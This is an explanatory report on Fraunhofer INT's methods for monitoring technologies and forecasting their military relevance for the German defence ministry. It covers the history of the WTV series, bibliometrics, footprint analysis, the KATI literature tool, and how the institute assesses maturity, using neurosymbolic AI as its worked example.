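# How Fraunhofer INT monitors technology and forecasts its military relevance

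## The institute, its clients and the forecast it produces

Fraunhofer INT is a research unit in Euskirchen, in western Germany, that advises the German defence ministry on future technology. Its initials stand for *Naturwissenschaftlich-Technische Trendanalysen*, the analysis of trends in science and technology. From 1974 until the end of 2025 it was a separate institute of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German applied research organisation with more than seventy institutes. In January 2026 it became part of a larger sister institute, Fraunhofer FKIE. Its main product for the ministry is the Defence Technologies Forecast, or WTV (*Wehrtechnische Vorausschau*), a continuing series of short analyses. Most cover a single future technology, with an estimate of how it will develop and recommendations for the ministry's planners.

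Fraunhofer INT began as a working group at the University of Kiel that studied how to detect radiation from nuclear weapons and what that radiation does, according to the institute's last annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024*. The group became part of an Institute for Radiation Protection, which set up a section for "trend analyses and forecasts" to support a desk in the defence ministry. In 1974 the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft took in the whole institute under a new name, and it moved to Euskirchen soon afterwards. The institute kept both lines of work, with one department writing about the future of technology and another testing what radiation and electromagnetic pulses do to electronics. At the end of 2022 the two departments and the administration had 134 staff, 70 of them scientists, and a total budget of about €17 million, according to *Jahresbericht 2022*.

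The fullest public account of the institute's working method is *Technologiefrühaufklärung im Verteidigungsbereich* (Grüne, 2013), written by a member of its staff. The text dates from July 2012, so it is good evidence of how the institute worked then and how it wanted others to see its work.

For Grüne, technology foresight covers a series of tasks: spotting technologies that may become important, analysing what they could do, forecasting how they will develop, judging what that means for the user, and getting the result into the user's planning. It draws on two kinds of search. Scanning is undirected reading across many subjects in the hope of finding something new. Monitoring follows a subject already judged important, such as battery research, year after year. Foresight supports research and technology (R&T) planning, which means deciding which projects get money. The ministry uses "research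 and technology" for roughly what a civilian company would call research and early development.

### The decision and the people who make it

Developing and buying military equipment can take decades, and the equipment still has to be up to date when it arrives. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Defense Technology Foresight*, the web page of the group that now writes the WTV, gives this contradiction as the reason for doing foresight. Grüne's example is the Eurofighter, which Germany first planned as the "Jäger 90" (Fighter 90). Armed forces' needs now change faster than such a large procurement can adapt, and Grüne knew of no satisfactory solution, even in theory.

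A ministry choosing research projects on such a timescale needs some idea of when different technologies will be ready. It also needs to know which ones it can leave to others. Grüne argues that civilian research and civilian markets have driven technical progress since the 1980s at the latest. The ministry's planners therefore bought what was on the market if they could. Otherwise, they looked for a market product they could adapt cheaply or for finished equipment from a NATO partner. They considered developing their own only when nothing else would do.

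Defence research therefore has to fill the gaps left by the civilian market. Certain weapons and protective technologies have no civilian market at all. Other products exist but have to be adapted, because civilian customers do not ask for equipment that survives hostile surroundings or works with existing military systems. To find these gaps, the institute has to follow science and technology in general before it asks about military use, so much of its defence forecast covers work in civilian laboratories.

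In 2012 the ministry was under pressure to choose between projects largely because budgets were shrinking. Grüne called the constant ranking of all research and armaments projects the central task of the ministry's planners. German policy has since turned towards building up the country's defences, and the ministry now talks more about speed. In the foreword to the ministry's research report for 2024, *Wehrwissenschaftliche Forschung*, research and innovation director Alexander Schott calls for shorter innovation cycles so that results reach the forces sooner. In February 2024 the ministry set up a research and innovation hub in its planning division. Fraunhofer INT has been helping the hub write a strategy, starting with basic questions such as what innovation is.

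The ministry (BMVg) commissions the WTV. Fraunhofer INT's *Defense Technology Foresight* names two further clients, both agencies under the ministry: the procurement office, BAAINBw, which equips the Bundeswehr (the German armed forces) and keeps its equipment running, and the Bundeswehr Planning Office, PlgABw.

Grüne also divides the readers by role. German defence planners distinguish the *Bedarfsträger*, the forces that need and use equipment, from the *Bedarfsdecker*, the armaments offices that supply it. The two sides discuss "capabilities", meaning what a force must be able to do, and meet in standing joint working groups. Even so, Grüne reports, they often form separate ideas of what is possible, threatening and necessary. Officers want to know what a technology would let soldiers do, or let an enemy do to them, while armaments officials want to know whether to start a project and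 who else is already working on it. The WTV has to cover both in the same few pages.

Grüne concedes that it is very rarely possible to show that the institute's work directly affected a client's decision. Research planning also depends heavily on politics, budgets and dealings between ministry offices that outsiders cannot observe. According to the chapter, the work is mainly valuable as long-range early warning, because it alerts planners to new lines of research they would otherwise discover late.

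### From binding plan to quarterly advice

Grüne dates the first version of the WTV to 1971, when the ministry produced it as a foundation document of its armaments division. The people who drew up other plans, such as the military-strategic concept for the Bundeswehr, had to work from it. According to the institute's anniversary history, INT took over responsibility for the WTV soon after the move to Euskirchen. Grüne gives a more exact sequence, in which INT had a supporting role from 1975 and sole responsibility as publisher only from 2000.

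After the Cold War, a 1990 directive from the head of the ministry's armaments division asked for a "value-free, exploratory" account of the situation and of foreseeable technological trends. Planners could still consult the WTV, but they no longer had to adopt its assumptions. It came out about every five years and aimed to cover everything, with a series of more detailed volumes to support it.

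That order determined how INT's staff worked. They compared major futures studies, survey publications and the structures of defence planning, and used them to build a system of terms covering every field of defence technology and every other field that might be relevant to it. They then used the literature to work through the entries one by one. Because the range of subjects was so wide, they relied mostly on review articles and other people's studies. The result was an encyclopaedia, which its users valued as a reference work.

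The reference work was a weak tool for making decisions, as Grüne says fairly plainly. No entry could go deep enough for a planner to act on it, and the ministry had expressly ruled out recommendations. The forecasts were thin because a sound description of current technology and research was often enough to satisfy readers of a reference work. New editions also came out too far apart. Officials changed jobs, and only every second one in charge of the subject ever received a new edition.

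Towards the end of the 2000s the ministry changed its order again because planners who had to keep re-ranking their projects wanted quicker, more detailed advice that was closer to their daily work. Since the beginning of 2011 the WTV has come out quarterly, and each analysis deals with one conspicuous topic. INT's analysts must look as far ahead as they can justify. They assess how mature and feasible the technology is, what defence could use it for, what threat it might pose and where it stands in current planning. They must also recommend action to armaments research planners and military capability analysts. The text is deliberately short because, in Grüne's experience, busy readers often leave longer documents unread.

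INT does not negotiate these recommendations with ministry offices or other interested parties. They are supposed to be the adviser's own unprejudiced opinion, though the adviser must take the ministry's known structures and aims into account. The independence is real but limited, since the team also checks before publication how the client is likely to receive the recommendations. This is sensible if they are to be read, but it could also weaken an unwelcome message, a risk Grüne does not discuss.

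One part of the series still includes no recommendations. In 2012 INT added an annual study that started from an imagined future system, such as a warship, and assessed whether the necessary technologies would exist in about thirty years. Grüne thought it made no sense to advise planners that far ahead and with so many technologies involved.

The WTV was no longer complete after the 2011 change. Grüne replies that a wide spread of topics adds up to an overall picture within a few years. That may be so, but the picture then depends heavily on which topics are chosen. An omission is fairly easy to notice in an encyclopaedia with a systematic table of contents, whereas in a series of single studies a technology that nobody proposes never appears.

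### What the series covers now

According to Fraunhofer INT's *Defense Technologies Forecast*, the WTV generally covers 13 topics a year. In 2023 these were nine individual technologies, two "visionary future concepts" (which developed from the yearly system study) and two updates of older analyses.

The nine technologies were:

- active muon radiography, which is imaging with penetrating particles from an artificial source
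- metal-air batteries
- MXenes, a family of very thin, two-dimensional materials
- small modular nuclear reactors, as a transportable supply of energy
- three-dimensional graphene structures
- automated machine learning, in which software takes over much of the work of building an AI model
- hydrogen from biological processes
- wing-in-ground-effect boats, which fly just above the water
- neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to reasoning with explicit symbols and rules

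The two concepts were the future of space as a military domain and artificial intelligence in unmanned mobile systems. The updates covered electronic skin, which INT had first analysed in 2016, and kinodynamic motion planning, the calculation of movements that a robot or vehicle can physically make. Three of the 13 topics had AI in their names. The most ambitious of these was the study of unmanned systems, which covered machines able to carry out complex missions on their own, on a battlefield with incomplete information and an uncooperative opponent.

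The muon study illustrates the kind of judgement the series offers. Cosmic rays constantly produce muons in the atmosphere, and researchers already use these muons to look inside underground structures, but a measurement can take days or months. A transportable source would be much faster, but at present only large accelerators reach the necessary energies. INT's analysts looked at progress in compact laser-driven accelerators and concluded that transportable sources "appear to be feasible in the near future". The published summary gives no year and makes no recommendation.

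Outsiders can see little more than this. The institute's page has summaries of three of the 2023 topics and only titles for the rest, and neither that page nor FKIE's current one lists topics for 2024, 2025 or 2026. INT's staff publish more in a monthly column in the magazine *Europäische Sicherheit und Technik*, where they describe technologies from their wider monitoring. In 2022 they collected more than 130 of these pieces, from 2009 to 2021, in a book. Readers can learn from the column what the institute finds interesting but not what it told the ministry to do, so nobody outside can easily compare the advice with what happened later.

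The WTV was the largest part of a research contract with the ministry that ran from 2017 to 2022, and *Jahresbericht 2022* reports a follow-on contract for four more years. Under the earlier contract, INT also wrote two reports a year on defence research in other countries and designed and ran an annual conference. At the conference, the ministry's own group of technology watchers submits future topics, and the ministry's research director assembles an official picture from them. INT also works for clients abroad, including Sweden's procurement agency.

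### The merger into FKIE

In April 2024 the executive board of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft decided to merge INT into FKIE, the Fraunhofer Institute for Communication, Information Processing and Ergonomics. The organisation's senate was still due to consider the matter in June. Fraunhofer FKIE's announcement, *Gemeinsam in die Zukunft* (2024), gave the strengthening of Fraunhofer's research portfolio as the reason. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft (2024) gave more of the background in its own statement, mentioning the flood of July 2021, which had destroyed much of the Euskirchen site, and research policies and budgets that were limiting the institute's room to develop.

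INT's last annual report gave 1 January 2026 as the merger date. A 2026 FKIE press release on the science news service idw describes the former INT as "part of Fraunhofer FKIE since early 2026", so the merger went through on schedule. The Euskirchen site remains open and is one of five locations that house FKIE's eleven research departments. FKIE knows the client well, since the defence ministry provided all its funding until it joined Fraunhofer in 2009.

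The foresight staff now form a department called Innovation Research and Technology Foresight, which has kept the abbreviation INT. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Innovation Research and Technology Foresight* describes five groups. Defence Technology Foresight writes the WTV and also advises NATO and the European Defence Agency. Corporate Technology Foresight does comparable work for companies, and Public Technology and Innovation Planning does it for public bodies. The KATI Lab develops the department's software for analysing publications and patents. The fifth group, Technology Foresight and University Hub, works on methods for the other groups and manages teaching and cooperation with universities.

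All five existed before the merger, with the same division of labour. The defence group's list of services still describes an in-depth analysis much as Grüne did in 2012, running from a definition of the topic through an estimate of its future to recommendations for action. This is reasonable evidence that the outline of the method has survived, but the list does not show how staff carry out each step today.

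## Finding and choosing technologies to study

INT bases its search for new technologies on what Grüne describes as an essentially linear model of development, in which a scientific discovery passes through successive stages of design and construction until it becomes a commercial product. If this model is roughly right, someone who reads basic research carefully can see products coming long before they reach a market or an opponent's arsenal. An older English brochure by the foresight staff now at Fraunhofer FKIE says only that basic research "usually" precedes technological innovations.

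Grüne accepts that markets and politics also steer technology, and that many things that work in a laboratory never find a buyer, but argues that technology, the economy and society together form a system too complex to forecast in useful detail. INT therefore limits itself to science and engineering, where the constraints are strictest. Demand and money can encourage an invention, but they cannot produce one that physics forbids or that engineers are unable to build. The analysts also read about social trends, military requirements and public funding programmes, but they mostly use this information afterwards, to explain what might speed up a development they have already found in the research.

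This argument is good for ruling technologies out. It helps less in choosing between several feasible ones, because cost, regulation and demand may then decide which one people use. Grüne also concedes that the approach somewhat neglects alternative futures because it concentrates on the most likely path, but defends it as a simplification that analysts can put into practice. That seems reasonable for the search stage, when misjudging a technology's market does less damage than missing the technology.

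The approach also depends on surprises being fairly rare. Grüne thinks they are rarer than people suppose, because new technology largely combines existing pieces. People are usually surprised by something that already existed but that they had not considered in that context. *Technologievorausschau für Verteidigung und Sicherheit*, a 2018 article on INT's work, goes further, stating that the institute's foresight makes it possible to recognise innovations "very early", and gives a series of examples. These show that INT has recognised some innovations early, but a reader would also need to know how many developments it missed.

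### Journals, conferences and other people's forecasts

The analysts look for core topics, which are research topics that move fast, have many possible uses and attract substantial effort. The effort requirement excludes curiosities, but it may also exclude a line of work pursued by only two or three groups until others join in.

For most of its history, INT relied on key sources, a fixed set of publications, usually specialist journals, that staff read continuously. In the early decades, INT had only a handful of scientists and no internet, so they had no other way to cover nearly all of technology. Staff choose the set so that someone who reads all of it should miss no major development. To check whether a journal belongs, Grüne suggests consulting subject experts, running sample searches, analysing citations or looking at impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's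 recent articles.

These checks favour what is already established. Experts tend to recommend journals in their own field, and widely cited journals have higher impact factors, so a new subject in an obscure journal could stay outside the set for some time. Grüne acknowledges that reading key sources guarantees nothing and must be combined with other methods. Large databases have since made it practical to search individual research papers as well as the reviews that summarise them, which gives analysts a better chance of finding new work before other observers do.

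Conferences reduce the delay further, because researchers often present results there a year or more before journals publish them. Grüne credits budget airlines with making scientific exchange across Europe much easier. But staff can attend only a limited number of meetings and have to know which research community to visit, so conferences are probably better for following a field than for discovering one.

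Monitoring journals and conferences misses unpublished work. Jovanović, John and Reschke of INT point out in *Footprint Analysis* (2009) that companies may forbid their researchers to publish and only apply for patents. Military laboratories also have reasons not to publish, and the resulting gap is a problem for a defence ministry.

From time to time the team also compares its picture with future studies by other institutions. This tests the grid of technology fields that organises the monitoring, as well as the main statements about trends and how much weight each deserves. The comparison can reveal a field that INT has left out altogether. It is less likely to reveal errors that other forecasters share, because they read much the same literature. Grüne cites research for the European Commission that found literature review to be the most common method in nearly 800 foresight studies. Exchanges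 with foresight teams in other countries help to correct national biases, though those teams also read international journals.

Fraunhofer FKIE now describes the department's scanning and monitoring as a "360° technology radar", so the ambition to look in every direction remains.

### From a search query to a picture of a field

Once analysts have a possible topic, they explore it through databases such as Web of Science and Scopus, which record publications and the works they cite. An analyst enters a first query, reads the results, removes irrelevant ones, picks up new terms and searches again. Each query can combine titles, abstracts, keywords, subject categories and references. Wikipedia is useful at the start for learning a field's vocabulary. Grüne calls the procedure "semi-automatic" at best because a competent scientist has to do so much of it by hand.

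A query finds only papers that use its search terms. Researchers in a young field often have no settled name for it, and the founding paper may predate the name that later becomes standard. Jovanović's 2011 doctoral thesis from INT, *Fußspuren in der Publikationslandschaft* ("Footprints in the publication landscape"), gives an example. Two other researchers had studied research on fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules, by searching titles for "fullerene" and "nanotube". Their search missed the 1985 paper that announced the discovery of fullerenes.

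Bibliometrics, the statistical analysis of publications and citations, begins with the results of such a query. The analyst first cleans the data, for instance by merging different names for the same university. INT wrote its own software library for this because the records are so inconsistent. The analyst then counts which keywords occur together in the same papers. If terms from separate disciplines start to appear together, a new field may be forming between them. The analyst also uses counts by institution to identify the leading groups and decide whose papers to read and whom to ask for an opinion. Finally, the analyst looks for a shift from basic to applied research, which under the linear model would mean that a technology is moving towards use.

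Fraunhofer FKIE's *Technology Foresight and University Hub* still lists much the same uses for bibliometrics: identifying relevant actors, finding key publications and tracing how a topic has developed. All of these describe the past and present. With its footprint analysis, INT tried to use such information to give advice about the future.

### Footprint analysis

Footprint analysis places a research topic on a map of basic and applied science and tracks its movement from year to year. The map's two axes, taken from the American political scientist Donald Stokes, show how far research is meant to advance understanding and how far it is meant for practical use. Stokes named the quadrants after typical researchers. Bohr's quadrant holds pure basic research, Edison's holds applied research, and Pasteur's holds work with both aims. Peterson's quadrant covers background work such as compiling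 maps or measuring physical constants. Unlike the linear model, the map allows a topic to be basic and applied at the same time.

In outline, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a "genesis article", the paper from which the topic grew, and collect every paper that cites it. For metamaterials, artificial structures that can bend light in ways natural materials do not, Jovanović and colleagues used a theoretical paper of 1968 by Veselago. By October 2008 this gave them a set of 2,228 articles.
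2. Extract the authors' keywords from that set and use them to write a query for Web of Science and for a patent database. This produces a second, usually larger set of papers and a set of patents.
3. Plot the growth of each set, and count how often the patents cite scientific literature. Frequent citations suggest that the technology still draws heavily on science.
4. Sort the publishing institutions into those oriented towards basic research, applied research or a mixture, and follow their shares over time.
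5. Calculate the topic's position on the map for each year. Scientists had rated the subject categories of Web of Science in a survey, and the position follows from the categories of the journals that carry the papers.
6. Compare the results with known patterns, such as the "double boom", in which interest in a technology rises, stagnates for years and then rises again.

Jovanović tried the method on six topics. String theory, biodiesel and the scanning tunnelling microscope were tests, because their place on the map was clear beforehand. The other three were new fields that INT had noticed in its own work.

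| Topic | Patents | Publishing institutions | Position on the map | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String theory | Hardly any | Over 90% basic | Bohr (basic) | None; no applications expected |
| Biodiesel | Strong growth | 30–40% applied | Edison (applied) | None; already in use |
| Scanning tunnelling microscope | Growth stagnating | 70–80% basic | Pasteur (both) | None |
| Self-healing materials | Few | 70–80% basic | Mostly Pasteur, with signs of a move towards Edison | Research organisations should take it up |
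| Metamaterials | Moderate growth | About 80% basic | Pasteur, moving towards Edison | The same, but cautiously, as many patents already exist |
| Spherical fullerenes | Declining | 80–90% basic | Pasteur, moving towards Edison | Companies should enter before a second boom |

The method placed the test topics correctly. This is encouraging, but string theory and biodiesel are so different that any useful method should be able to separate them.

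Jovanović identifies most of the following weaknesses. Choosing the genesis article is highly subjective. For string theory, it was the paper that set off a later revival of the subject, and for biodiesel there was no suitable article. The map rested on only 53 usable questionnaires, and some subject categories had a single rating while others had up to 42. Each paper also inherited all of its journal's categories, whatever its own topic. Publications cover only part of research and development, which in the United States in 2008 was about 18% basic research, 22% applied research and 60% development.

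### Can old publications forecast anything?

Grüne asks whether bibliometrics as a whole can forecast, since the method is retrospective by nature, and concludes that it can only do so with a suitable model of how research topics develop. INT's candidate was footprint analysis. Another option is to treat ideas like infections and describe their spread with the mathematics of epidemics.

In the fullerene case, the interpretation depended heavily on the choice of model. Publications on the subject had boomed, stagnated and begun to rise again around 2004, which looked like the start of a second boom. But the curve of papers citing the genesis article could also have meant that the subject had reached its ceiling, as another research group had concluded. Jovanović preferred the double-boom interpretation because the wider set of papers was growing, even though patents were falling and little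 else suggested a move towards application. Stagnation between booms can last fifteen years or longer, so even a correct diagnosis would not help a company much with timing.

The method is a careful way of describing where a topic stands, but none of the six cases tested a forecast. To do that, the analyst would have to cut off the data at some past year, predict what came next and compare the prediction with events, preferably for topics that failed as well as for successes. The thesis declared the method fully developed and ready for use in research institutions and companies. A year later Grüne wrote that it needed further development and evaluation, which seems fairer.

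### KATI

Since then INT has put most of its effort into KATI (Knowledge Analytics for Technology and Innovation), a general tool for exploring the literature. INT developed it because no team can read everything. Scientists published more than three million papers in 2021 alone, according to the talk *Data Driven Foresight* (John, 2023). The talk also calls bibliometrics a kind of seismograph of science, which suits a tool for noticing change early, since seismographs record earthquakes but do not predict them.

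KATI holds metadata such as titles, authors, institutions, keywords and citations. It covered almost 60 million publications when the team first presented it in August 2017, and Fraunhofer INT's *On the pulse of science with KATI* predicted that the total would pass 80 million during 2024. A separate version for outside customers uses Dimensions, a commercial database with more than 120 million publications. KATI stores the metadata in a graph database, which breaks information into short statements linking two things, such as "Paper A was written by Author X". An analyst can follow the links from a paper to its author, then to the author's institute and everything else the institute has published.

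The Dimensions data also reduce two of the problems with footprint analysis. According to Fraunhofer INT's announcement of the cooperation, each institution has a unique identifier, and trained algorithms classify each article individually instead of giving it its journal's categories. The team later added patents, which give some insight into research inside companies. Patents needed a different data model because each has owners as well as inventors, and several important dates instead of one, as Fraunhofer INT's *Why, and how do we analyze patents?* explains.

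One of KATI's main functions, the "reference-citation plot", helps an analyst who is new to a subject decide what to read first. John, Fritsche and Gülden (2021) introduced it together with measures of how many disciplines a paper draws on and how many later cite it. Users can also compare institutions, look for new fields of application and build complex queries by dragging and dropping. The procurement office BAAINBw has helped fund the research. All Fraunhofer employees have had access to KATI since 2023.

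KATI has made only modest use of AI for most of its existence. In 2023 John placed it at the stage of user interfaces and simple machine learning, such as clustering (grouping similar items). A year later Fraunhofer INT still described the use of large language models in foresight as an open scientific question. The current English version of Fraunhofer FKIE's page *KATI® Lab* lists statistics, machine learning, data mining, language processing and "AI algorithms". The German version omits "AI algorithms" but is otherwise the same, so the phrase may not be significant.

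The same page includes a promise to identify signals, patterns and trends, but no figures on how often these pointed to technologies that later mattered. It lists more than twenty publications, the latest from 2025, on subjects such as patent analysis, job advertisements as a data source and cognitive biases in data-driven decisions. Fraunhofer INT reports that the reference-citation plot, a reading aid, has proved very useful, based on its staff's own experience. There is no comparable evidence that KATI is useful for forecasting. Fraunhofer INT (2020) described the goal as using data to generate statements about technological futures "or at least" to support them, and it has shown only that data can support them.

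### Why INT trusts its own scientists

INT employs scientists and engineers from a range of disciplines to assess what the searches turn up. Many other foresight teams specialise in methods and bring in outside experts for the science. Grüne argues that people who understand the concepts behind technical terms can tell what is really new in a development, recognise when two groups use different words for the same thing, and discuss the subject seriously with specialists. A team that knows only the vocabulary may misunderstand the experts without noticing.

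Outside experts have other drawbacks. The best are usually overworked and see no benefit to their own research in helping with a general forecast. They specialise in a subdiscipline, often in one school within it, whereas interesting forecasts tend to come from connections between lines of research. Grüne adds that etiquette in German academia discourages researchers from commenting on the work of colleagues in neighbouring fields. Outside experts are also not used to putting dates on developments.

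INT therefore uses outsiders mainly to check and complete what its staff have found by reading. It sends out questionnaires, conducts interviews, commissions written opinions and holds workshops. It can also run a more formal Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. These exercises take a lot of work and tend to pull participants towards the majority opinion, which is a particular problem when looking for emerging topics that most experts have not yet taken up. Sternfeld, Kucharavy and colleagues (2025) consider Delphi surveys hard to carry out for fast-moving technologies. In *PromptSight*, a project with the Swiss defence procurement office armasuisse, they experiment with forecasts from language models instead.

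Grüne's case against relying on outsiders is persuasive, but some of it also applies to INT. The chapter lists a shared scientific language and many years of continuity in staff and contracts among the team's strengths. But people with similar training who have worked together for years can come to overlook the same things, and a permanent group can develop its own majority opinion. The chapter mentions a slight language barrier between the life sciences and the physical and engineering sciences, which is one place a blind spot might form. Outside experts are most useful here if the team consults them before settling on its topics, and not only to confirm a finished analysis.

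### The topic-selection workshop

The whole foresight team chooses topics for the WTV. In a moderated brainstorming session, members start with candidates they have noted during other work and add more from every field of technology. A suggestion may be a technology in the narrow sense, such as wireless communication by ultraviolet light, or it may start from an application, such as an all-electric ship. Further ideas come from NATO's assessment games, when participants identify a troubling military capability and analysts work backwards to the technologies it would need.

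The team then discusses the candidates against two sets of criteria. One set concerns the relevance of the topic itself, meaning how fast the research is moving, how widely people could use the results, how defence could use them, and what future the topic has given surrounding technologies and foreseeable demand. The team therefore considers demand at this stage, although the linear model largely set it aside.

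To judge a topic's suitability for the client, the team considers whether it has already covered something similar, whether the topics in a quarterly volume are varied enough, and how much attention the topic is receiving in the ministry or among defence forecasters abroad. Grüne does not say how much each factor counts, or whether attention counts for or against a topic. Subjects the ministry is already discussing will find readers, but they are also the ones on which it least needs early warning. If the team regularly chose topics because they were receiving attention, the series would drift towards fashionable subjects.

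For each topic it selects, the team writes a short, clear definition and a first list of search keywords. Foresight and planning specialists then work on the topic in parallel, so they need to start from the same definition.

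## Judging maturity and military relevance

While INT's technology specialists forecast how a chosen topic will develop, its planning specialists find out what Germany and other countries already intend to do with it. The two groups then write the recommendation together.

Neurosymbolic AI, one of the nine technologies in the 2023 series, is a good example of this process because INT has published part of its thinking. In November 2024 INT released a one-page article by the analyst Klaus Ruhlig on the technology, its possible civilian uses and its current state (Fraunhofer INT, 2024). The article gives no dates, military assessment or recommendation, so outsiders have to infer these from the general procedure that Grüne describes.

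### Definition and state of the art

The analyst first expands the short definition into a fuller description that distinguishes the topic from related ones and sets out the state of the art. For neurosymbolic AI, this means explaining two older approaches. Artificial neural networks learn from examples by adjusting very many parameters. They account for most of the recent progress in AI, but they need a lot of training data, and people usually cannot trace how they arrive at a result. Symbolic AI applies explicit rules to symbols that represent things in the world. Given that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is a human, it derives that Socrates is mortal, and a person can check every step. Neurosymbolic systems are meant to combine the learning of neural networks with the reasoning of symbolic AI.

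INT judged the field to be at a relatively early stage. Researchers were trying several designs, which differed partly in how tightly they coupled the two halves, and none dominated. Existing systems were typically good at learning or at drawing conclusions, but not both. This limitation is probably the most useful finding for a forecast, because it shows what researchers still have to achieve.

### Forecasting maturity

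The analyst then projects the observed trends into the future and estimates when the technology will be mature, if a serious estimate is possible. Grüne relies mainly on the team's experience of how fast each field moves. Analysts check their estimates against futures studies, experts' predictions and their own past forecasts. Researchers' predictions need particular care, since Grüne finds that researchers tend to overestimate what their field will achieve soon and underestimate what it will achieve in the long run.

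Grüne accepts that such estimates are partly subjective. The aim is for others with the same data, qualifications and experience to reach essentially the same result, which Grüne compares to reproducibility in the natural sciences. INT could test this by giving the same topic to two separate teams, although both could agree and still be wrong. Grüne mentions no such trial.

Any projection also has to assume that something stays constant, whether that is the present situation, a trend or an underlying structure. People extend straight lines well but are poor at judging exponential growth, or growth that levels off. Suppose a quantity doubles from 1 to 2 in two years. If it keeps doubling every two years, it will reach 32 after ten years, whereas a straight line through the same two points gives 6. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 4 can also pass through both points, and it gives just under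 4. All three curves fit the data, so the analyst needs another reason to choose between them, such as a known physical limit.

A technology's progress also depends on the market and on other technologies that support it or compete with it. Neural networks, for example, are both a component of neurosymbolic AI and its main competitor. If they learn to reason reliably by themselves, developers will have less need to add symbolic methods.

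Grüne uses several historical cases to show how hard it is to judge timing. In 1988 researchers led by Albert Fert and Peter Grünberg discovered giant magnetoresistance, a large change in the electrical resistance of stacks of very thin magnetic layers in a magnetic field. Manufacturers were using the effect in hard disks nine years later, which was extraordinarily fast for a new physical effect. Grüne notes that storage capacity could not have kept growing at its usual rate without it. Disk makers therefore badly needed something like it, which probably explains much of the speed. An analyst reading only the physics journals would have had trouble seeing that need.

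The Aérotrain was a French high-speed vehicle that ran along a track on a cushion of air. In 1974 it set a speed record of 430 km/h, and its developers won a contract for a regular passenger line. The TGV, which ran on ordinary rails, was still 100 km/h slower. An analyst in 1974 had good grounds for backing the Aérotrain, yet the TGV became the standard French high-speed train and the Aérotrain disappeared. A better estimate of the Aérotrain's technical maturity would not have helped the analyst predict this, because it had already worked at full speed.

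Basic research can also overturn what specialists believe to be possible. Theoretical calculations had indicated for decades that graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, could not exist. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov made it in 2004. A perfectly flat layer would be unstable, but real graphene is slightly rippled. Such discoveries are a problem for INT because it relies on physical constraints to rule technologies out, and analysts can only apply those constraints as scientists currently understand them. Careful readers of basic research can still notice such a discovery early, though they cannot know whether it will lead to anything.

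Because of these uncertainties, Grüne prefers the phrase "short to medium term" to "in five years". The analyst should also state what the forecast depends on, so that readers can see where it might fail.

### Words, scores and checkable claims

INT writes all its WTV assessments in words instead of giving scores. Grüne argues that scores would make very different topics look comparable when they often are not. The best-known scoring system is the technology readiness level (TRL), which NASA and the US defence department developed. It runs from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a proven system. INT found TRLs unsuitable for its own foresight but uses them in work for other clients, such as FMV, the Swedish procurement agency.

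Grüne does not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that FMV asked for TRLs. INT's staff can evidently assign them, so the objection must be to the effect the scores would have in the WTV.

It is reasonable to object to giving a whole topic a single technology readiness level (TRL). Neurosymbolic AI is a family of designs, some of which may be close to use while others are still ideas, and a single score would hide this. Two topics with the same score can also be very different distances from use, because developers can distribute software soon after it works, while a new battery may need a factory first. Above all, a TRL describes only the present. The Aérotrain would have scored well in 1974, but it never entered commercial service.

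But vague forecasts are hard to check. If INT forecasts that a technology will mature in the "short to medium term", nobody can say by what year the forecast would be proved wrong. The same is true of its published claim that transportable muon sources appear feasible "in the near future". Without dates, the ministry cannot work out how often the WTV is right. INT's method includes learning from its past forecasts, and the lack of dates makes that difficult too.

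Readers may invent numbers even when a forecast uses only words. The Bundeswehr Planning Office used to label its trends with phrases such as "will probably" and "could". According to its *Methodenunterstützung im Rahmen der Trendanalyse* (2019), the office dropped these phrases partly because some readers tried to convert them into percentages. It also thought they suggested more certainty than anyone could have about the next 25 years. Its staff still used numbers to compare trends, scoring from 0 to 3 how strongly each of 70 trends influenced the others and ranking the trends by their relevance to the Bundeswehr.

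TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation that advises the Dutch defence ministry, is more explicit about time. In *TNO Technology Assessment Framework*, Osinga, Soldaat and colleagues (2024) suggest defining the short term as up to five years, the medium term as five to ten and the long term as more than ten. They group TRLs into four phases: exploration (1–3), development (4–6), demonstration (7–8) and implementation (9). Assessors then consider a technology's impact and how feasible it is to deploy, including its cost and whether the organisation has the knowledge to absorb it.

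TNO's worked example also shows how TRLs can mislead. A fictitious client asks which technologies will matter most for air forces over the next 15 years, and Osinga and colleagues consider TRLs 4 to 8 probably the most relevant. An analyst who had applied this filter to computing in 1988 would have excluded giant magnetoresistance, which was then at the bottom of the scale but was in products nine years later.

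The "technology galaxy", a chart in Fraunhofer INT's *Annual Report 2023*, sorts topics into short, medium and long term but does not define these bands in years. INT could define them in years, as TNO does, and still keep its verbal assessments. Readers could then eventually check the forecasts, and INT would not need a common score for batteries and software.

### From a component to a mission

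Before the assessments begin, the author presents the draft forecast to the rest of the technology team at a cross-checking workshop. The group discusses two sets of questions, one about links to other technologies and one about military uses and capabilities. A materials scientist may know of an obstacle that a computer scientist has missed, or recognise that two topics depend on the same advance.

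The author then assesses civilian development in general terms, covering possible applications, the main research groups, open problems, competing technologies, drawbacks and legal difficulties. Much of Fraunhofer INT's public article on neurosymbolic AI is this kind of assessment. It suggests that explanations people can follow would be valuable in medicine, and that explicit rules could help software meet the formal requirements of programming. In an autonomous vehicle, the symbolic half could monitor the neural half to ensure it follows safety rules.

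For the military assessment, INT reasons step by step from the technology to a mission. A technology becomes part of a component, and components make up a system such as an aircraft or a radio. Trained people with the right systems give a force a capability, which allows it to carry out certain missions. Grüne's scheme has six groups of capabilities: command, intelligence and reconnaissance, effectiveness in operations, mobility, survivability and protection, and support and endurance. The analyst considers which of these the technology would strengthen, what military disadvantages it has and how an opponent could use it.

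INT has not published this step for neurosymbolic AI, but its civilian examples suggest how it might reason. The safety monitor could be a component of an unmanned supply truck. The truck would be the system, the capability would be delivering supplies without risking a driver, and the mission might be supporting troops in a city. One disadvantage is that rules written for public roads could stop the truck when driving off the road would be safer. In another published example, INT says neurosymbolic systems may be more resistant to inputs designed to make an AI system fail, such as an altered image that it misidentifies. This would matter more to an army than to most civilian users because an army's opponents have a strong reason to try such attacks.

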